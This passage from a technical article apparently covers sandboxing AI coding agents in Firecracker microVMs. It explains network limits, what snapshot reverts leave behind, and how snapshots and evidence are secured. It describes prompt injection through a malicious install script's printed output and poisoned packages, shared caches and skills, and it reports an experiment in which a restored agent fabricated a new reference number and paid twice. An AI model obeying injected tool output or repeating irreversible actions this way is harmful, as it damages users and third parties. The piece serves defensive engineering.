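| Approach | Cost to useful work | Network risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No network | the agent can't install packages, download files or use online services | none through the network card |
| Local package mirror | some packages are missing or old, and somebody has to maintain the mirror | attacks on the mirror, and messages left in it |
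| Network only during setup | the agent can't add packages or data later | malicious code that runs during setup |

Giving the guest no network access is the easiest option to understand and test. It suits simple calculations and tests of code whose packages the operator has installed in advance. Commands and results can still travel over the vsock, but the agent program has to run outside the guest to reach the model.

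A mirror is more useful to a coding agent, but OpenAI's experience shows that the operator has to treat it as a likely target. A mirror that fetches packages on request needs its own internet connection, which an attacker may be able to use. The operator can avoid this by filling the mirror in advance and then disconnecting it, but the agent will sometimes request a missing package and have to wait or find another way to do the task. The operator should also make the mirror read-only for guests, so code in one sandbox can't leave messages or altered packages for another.

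A mirror doesn't make its packages safe, either. If it had copied the poisoned version of jscrambler, it would have delivered the same malware. A mirror can delay new releases for a few days, which gives researchers time to find such malware but also delays urgent security fixes.

The operator can limit network access to setup by installing packages first and closing the network before running the agent's code. Vercel can change the network rules while a sandbox is running, so the agent's programs don't have to restart. The operator has to confirm that the change succeeded, because the old rules stay in force if it fails. With Firecracker, the operator can also do the setup once, while building the snapshot, and start every clone with the network already closed.

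This works well if the operator knows what the task needs. But Sivaraman and colleagues found that agents often need new packages partway through a session. Unless the snapshot already has them, the agent has to stop and ask for access.

The order of the setup steps also affects whether data can leak. Vercel's example installs packages, downloads a dataset and then closes the network. A malicious package could leave a program running that reads the dataset as it arrives and sends it out before the network closes. It would be safer to install the packages, close the network, and only then copy private data into the guest from the host.

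Reopening the network at the end carries the same risk. Vercel suggests reopening it to send results once the user has approved, then closing it again. A malicious program could wait in the background until the network reopens. The operator can avoid this by leaving the network closed and having the agent program collect the results from outside. On E2B, for example, running commands and copying files both work without DNS inside the guest.

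## What a revert does not undo

A revert deletes only the guest's private memory and disk layer. Anything the commands sent elsewhere remains. If an agent program outside the guest collects the results, the network can stay closed, but the results still leave the microVM.

### One installation and its effects

Suppose a service restores a clean snapshot at 10:00 so that an agent can update a project's packages and run its tests. The agent program runs outside the guest, and the guest can reach a package registry and the team's issue tracker. At 10:02 the agent installs the packages, one of which has a malicious install script. The script saves a program in the home folder, starts it in the background, adds code to a file in the project's build folder, posts a comment on the issue tracker and prints an instruction to run another command. At 10:06 the tests pass, and the agent program copies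 out the test report and the build folder. The service reverts the microVM at 10:07.

| Effect | Does the revert remove it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| File in the home folder | yes | nothing |
| Background process | yes | anything it sent out before 10:07 |
| Altered build file | only in the guest | the copy that the agent program collected |
| Comment on the issue tracker | no | the comment, and any emails the tracker sent about it |
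| Printed message | only in the guest | copies in the agent's conversation history and in logs |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the change can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The file in the home folder meets all three. The comment may fail all three, because the snapshot doesn't include the issue tracker, the agent's account may not have permission to delete comments, and colleagues may already have read this one.

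Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes by how hard their effects are to undo. The lowest class is for reading. Of the 203 tools in the other classes, they put 115 in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. The exact share of tools in the highest class is therefore uncertain, but most of the disagreements suggest that the draft understated how hard the effects are to undo.

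### How commands and results travel

A revert does not undo effects that are meant to outlast the run, such as a test result. Dong and colleagues describe how DeltaBox saves the sandbox before running tests and restores it once it has the result. This removes the caches and temporary files that tests leave behind but keeps the result. An attacker's text and files can leave the sandbox by the same route as the result.

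A common design puts a small service in the guest to run commands. If the operator starts it before taking the snapshot, it is ready as soon as a clone resumes. The agent program can reach it over the vsock, which according to Debian's *vsock(7)* works independently of the virtual machine's network settings. A typical exchange has these steps:

1. A program on the host opens the local socket that Firecracker provides for the microVM, and names the port where the guest's service is listening.
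2. Firecracker confirms the connection. From then on, as the documentation of Hyper, a project built on Firecracker, explains, the socket is a plain pipe for bytes.
3. The host program sends the command. One software library, documented in *Module vsock*, puts the length in front of each message so that the receiver knows where it ends.
4. The guest's service runs the command and returns its output and exit status, a number that indicates success or failure.
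5. The agent program adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model again.

The serial console is a simpler route, but it mixes everything the guest prints into one stream, which Firecracker sends to its own output.

A command running as root can replace the guest's service, so an attacker may control every part of a reply, including the exit status. In the example, the test report proves only that something in the guest reported a pass. The operator can rerun the original tests in a fresh microVM, but this helps little if that microVM installs the same malicious package.

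The host program also needs to limit the size of a reply and how long it waits for one. When it unpacks returned files, it has to reject paths and symbolic links that lead outside the destination folder. Otherwise a returned archive could overwrite files on the host, much as the jailer's flaws could have allowed.

### What stays in the conversation

The script's printed message reaches the model along with the legitimate output. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its threat model, where an attacker who influences a tool's replies can steer the agent's next actions. Labelling the output as untrusted may help, but a model can still follow instructions in it.

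Reverting the microVM doesn't remove the message from a conversation stored outside it. If the agent continues at 10:08 in a clean clone, the model receives the same message again and may run the command it contains, which could infect the new clone.

Deleting the recent conversation solves this but also removes the agent's record of what it did outside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new access key and fails before recording it. After returning to an earlier state, the agent requests a second key and manages only that one. The first key still works, but the agent has no record of it.

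*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a restored agent would repeat an external action. The researchers connected Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, to a simulated bank that recognized duplicate payments by their reference numbers. In all 10 trials that restored an earlier state, the agent paid twice because it made up a new reference number for the second payment. None of the 10 trials without a restore produced a duplicate.

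Ten trials with one model can't establish how often this happens in general. But Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

If a revert restores the files but keeps the conversation, the conversation may still contain passing test results for files that no longer exist. Cline, a coding agent, lets its users restore the files, the task history or both. After any partial restore, the agent program should tell the model the machine's current state.

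Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate log of irreversible actions. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent repeated an earlier request, the system would return the old response without repeating the action. If the request differed in substance, for example by paying someone else, the system would block it until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work. They haven't built this system yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attack could mislead it.

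An agent that uses the shell needs a broader log than one that uses only separate tools. The install script posted its comment without going through the agent program, so a log of the agent's commands would include the installation but not the post. The host's firewall could record the connection, and also its contents if it decrypts the traffic.

### Files that run later on another machine

Code added to the build folder may do nothing in the sandbox. It becomes dangerous when somebody collects a copy and runs it on a laptop or publishes it on the company's website, where the microVM no longer confines it.

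Source code is not the only kind of returned file that can run. Docker's *Isolation layers* covers sandboxes that use microVMs other than Firecracker, but its warnings apply to any returned project:

| File | When it may run |
|---|---|
| Git hook, a script in a project's hidden Git folder | when the user commits or pushes code |
| Configuration for automated tests | when the user pushes code to a shared server |
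| Build file | during a build or an installation |
| Editor settings | when the user opens the project |
| Settings for a coding agent | when the agent starts |

Docker advises users to review these files as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger. Git hooks need a separate check because they don't appear in Git's usual list of changes. The University of Cambridge likewise advises reviewing an agent's changes before merging them, even if the agent ran in a sandbox.

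Review works best on a short text change to a few named files. Few people could find a malicious addition in a large compiled program, so it is safer to discard the collected build, review the source, and rebuild it on a trusted machine. The rebuild must not use the same malicious package. The agent program can also reject changes to hooks and settings unless the task calls for them, so the reviewer has less to read.

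### Folders and caches shared between runs

Some sandboxes write directly to a folder on the user's computer. In Docker's direct mode, the agent's changes appear there immediately, so deleting the microVM does not undo them. Docker also warns about hard links, which give one file several names. If a file in the shared folder also has a name outside it, the agent's changes to the file appear under that name too.

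Docker's clone mode prevents the guest from changing the original project folder by giving it read-only access to that folder and a private copy to work on. The user then fetches the agent's commits and chooses which to apply. But the guest can still read everything in the original folder, including untracked files that contain passwords.

Docker's local sandboxes can also put text on the user's clipboard, which the user might then paste into a terminal. By default, supported agents share a folder of skills, which are reusable instructions and tools. If a hostile script could change a skill, another agent might load the changed version long after the first sandbox was gone.

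A shared package cache poses a similar problem for hosted services. Downloading the same packages for every task is slow, so an operator may let all guests use one cache. If guests can write to it, a malicious script can replace a package that a clean clone installs later. Unni avoids this by putting package caches in the original disk image, where one clone's changes don't reach the others. An operator who needs a cache that grows should have a trusted program add packages and give guests read-only access.

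Persistent customer storage is harder to protect because the customer wants the agent's changes to last. The service can keep dated versions of the files so that the customer can restore one from before a problem, but this works only if somebody notices the problem while that version still exists.

### Undoing changes in outside services

To undo the comment on the issue tracker, somebody has to send another request that deletes it, which programmers call a compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes using the saga pattern, a long-established method that pairs each step of a long operation with a step that reverses it. In Yan's example, an agent rents a cloud server and then fails a later check. Restoring the agent's files would leave the server running, so the system also has to tell the cloud provider to shut it down.

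*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, and requires explicit permission for them. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible outside actions. Approval is reasonable for a few important requests, but the Claude Code tests suggest that people who see too many requests stop catching the dangerous ones. Requiring approval also does not stop a script that posts without asking.

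Even a reversible change can be hard to undo if other people have built on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that somebody else edited after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the other person's work. Merging the two sets of changes preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created could also delete a row another user had since added.

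Dong and colleagues mention two other ways to handle changes to remote data. The outside service can treat a group of changes as a transaction, which it either completes or cancels as a whole, or the system can defer the agent's outgoing requests. In the example, a program on the host could hold the comment until someone had reviewed the task, and delete it if the microVM was reverted. Deferring works well for messages and publications, since nobody outside sees them before the review, but it doesn't work when the agent needs the outside service's reply to continue.

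*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### When the snapshot is the problem

Suppose the operator finds the installation slow and saves a new snapshot at 10:05 with the packages already in place. This snapshot also contains the script's malware, its running process and the altered build file. Background services and scheduled jobs resume with everything else in a snapshot, as AWS notes for Lambda MicroVMs, so every revert to the 10:05 snapshot would resume the malware.

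An operator can avoid this by building every template from a trusted system image, installing chosen versions of packages, comparing them with known checksums, and taking the snapshot before any agent has used the machine. The checksums show that the packages are the ones the operator chose, but not that they are harmless. If their installation scripts run during the build, the operator has to trust those too.

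A clean template can still contain secrets. A program that read a password during the build may keep it in memory after the password file is deleted, and the guest's kernel may have a copy in its page cache. Every clone then starts with that password in memory, where a command with root access can search for it. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* lists protecting such secrets among the problems that saving memory creates. The safest approach is to build without real credentials and supply them after the restore, or to use credential brokering.

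Restoring a snapshot can also bring back a single-use access token, so deleting the token inside the guest after use is not enough to prevent its reuse. Zheng and colleagues tested a simulated approval service that checked only a token's signature, and both attempts to reuse a token succeeded. When the service kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

Templates also become outdated. The saved memory includes the guest's kernel, so a snapshot from before the Copy Fail fix restores a vulnerable kernel even on an updated host. If an agent updates software in a clone, the next revert removes the update. To fix the software for everyone, the operator has to rebuild the template and stop using the old one.

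With weekly rebuilds, a fix released just after one build is not included until the next, almost seven days later. More frequent rebuilds shorten that delay but can bring in malware sooner. A rebuild on the day of the jscrambler attack could have put the poisoned version in every clone. Operators can reduce this risk without delaying security fixes by holding back other new releases for a while.

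Long sessions are harder to update. When Unni's users return to a saved sandbox after several months, restoring it brings back the old kernel along with their open programs. Replacing the kernel normally requires rebooting the guest, which ends those programs.

### What Firecracker's checksum detects

Someone with access to the storage could also alter a clean snapshot. Firecracker's threat model treats snapshot files as trusted, along with the host and the instructions Firecracker receives there. Around version 1.5, the only integrity check was a 64-bit CRC checksum on the state file. If it didn't match, Firecracker reported an error and exited.

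An attacker could get past this check by altering the state file and recalculating its CRC, or by changing a program in the memory or disk files, which the CRC didn't cover.

Firecracker leaves authenticating and encrypting snapshots to the operator, and recommends both when snapshots move from a repository to a host over a network. To authenticate a snapshot, the build system can sign a list of strong checksums of all its files, and each host can check the signature and the files before using them. The signing key has to stay off the hosts and the storage servers, or an attacker who controls one of them could sign altered files.

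Checking all the snapshot files before each restore would be slow. At 1 GB per second, checking a 512 MiB memory file takes about half a second, over six times as long as E2B says a sandbox takes to start. An operator can instead check the files once, when they arrive on the host, and then prevent other programs from changing them. This protection has to last as long as any clone is running.

In Unni's system, a host could check stored data one piece at a time, as it fetches each piece. The system names each piece after its SHA-256 hash, a strong checksum, which the host could recalculate and compare with the name. Unni uses the hashes to avoid storing duplicates, and they would detect tampering only if the operator also protected the list of pieces that make up a disk.

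Encryption protects the secrets in a stored snapshot from people who copy the files. AWS's *Security model for Lambda SnapStart* says that AWS encrypts the snapshots it uses to start Lambda functions faster, and lets customers manage the key. But a running guest needs to read its memory unencrypted, so this encryption can't hide a password saved in the snapshot from a command running in a clone.

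### Evidence disappears with the machine

The revert at 10:07 deleted the script's program and process, so if a colleague asks about the strange comment a week later, the service may no longer be able to identify which package posted it. Docker similarly deletes the virtual machine and everything in it when a user removes a sandbox.

The easiest evidence to keep is a record made outside the guest of commands and their output, network connections, package versions, checksums of returned files, and the snapshot the run started from. A command with root access can falsify the guest's own logs, but it can't change the outside record without escaping the microVM or gaining access to the system that stores the record. The recorded output can still be false, since it came from the guest. Firecracker doesn't save its log and metrics settings in a snapshot, so the operator has to set them again for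 every restored microVM.

Logs may not show what a hidden program did. To find out, the service needs a copy of the guest's disk layer and memory, taken before the revert. A diff snapshot keeps the memory copy small, but the operator has to turn on change tracking when restoring the microVM, before anyone knows whether the run will be suspicious.

Suppose a service runs 10,000 tasks a day, and each changes 20 MiB of memory and 320 MiB of disk. Keeping all of the changes would take:

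10,000 × (20 + 320) = 3,400,000 MiB, or about 3.2 TiB a day

Most services would probably keep full copies only of runs that triggered an alert, or keep every copy for a few hours in case its run triggers one. The copies may contain customers' files, passwords and working malware, so the service has to encrypt them, restrict who can open them and delete them on a fixed date.
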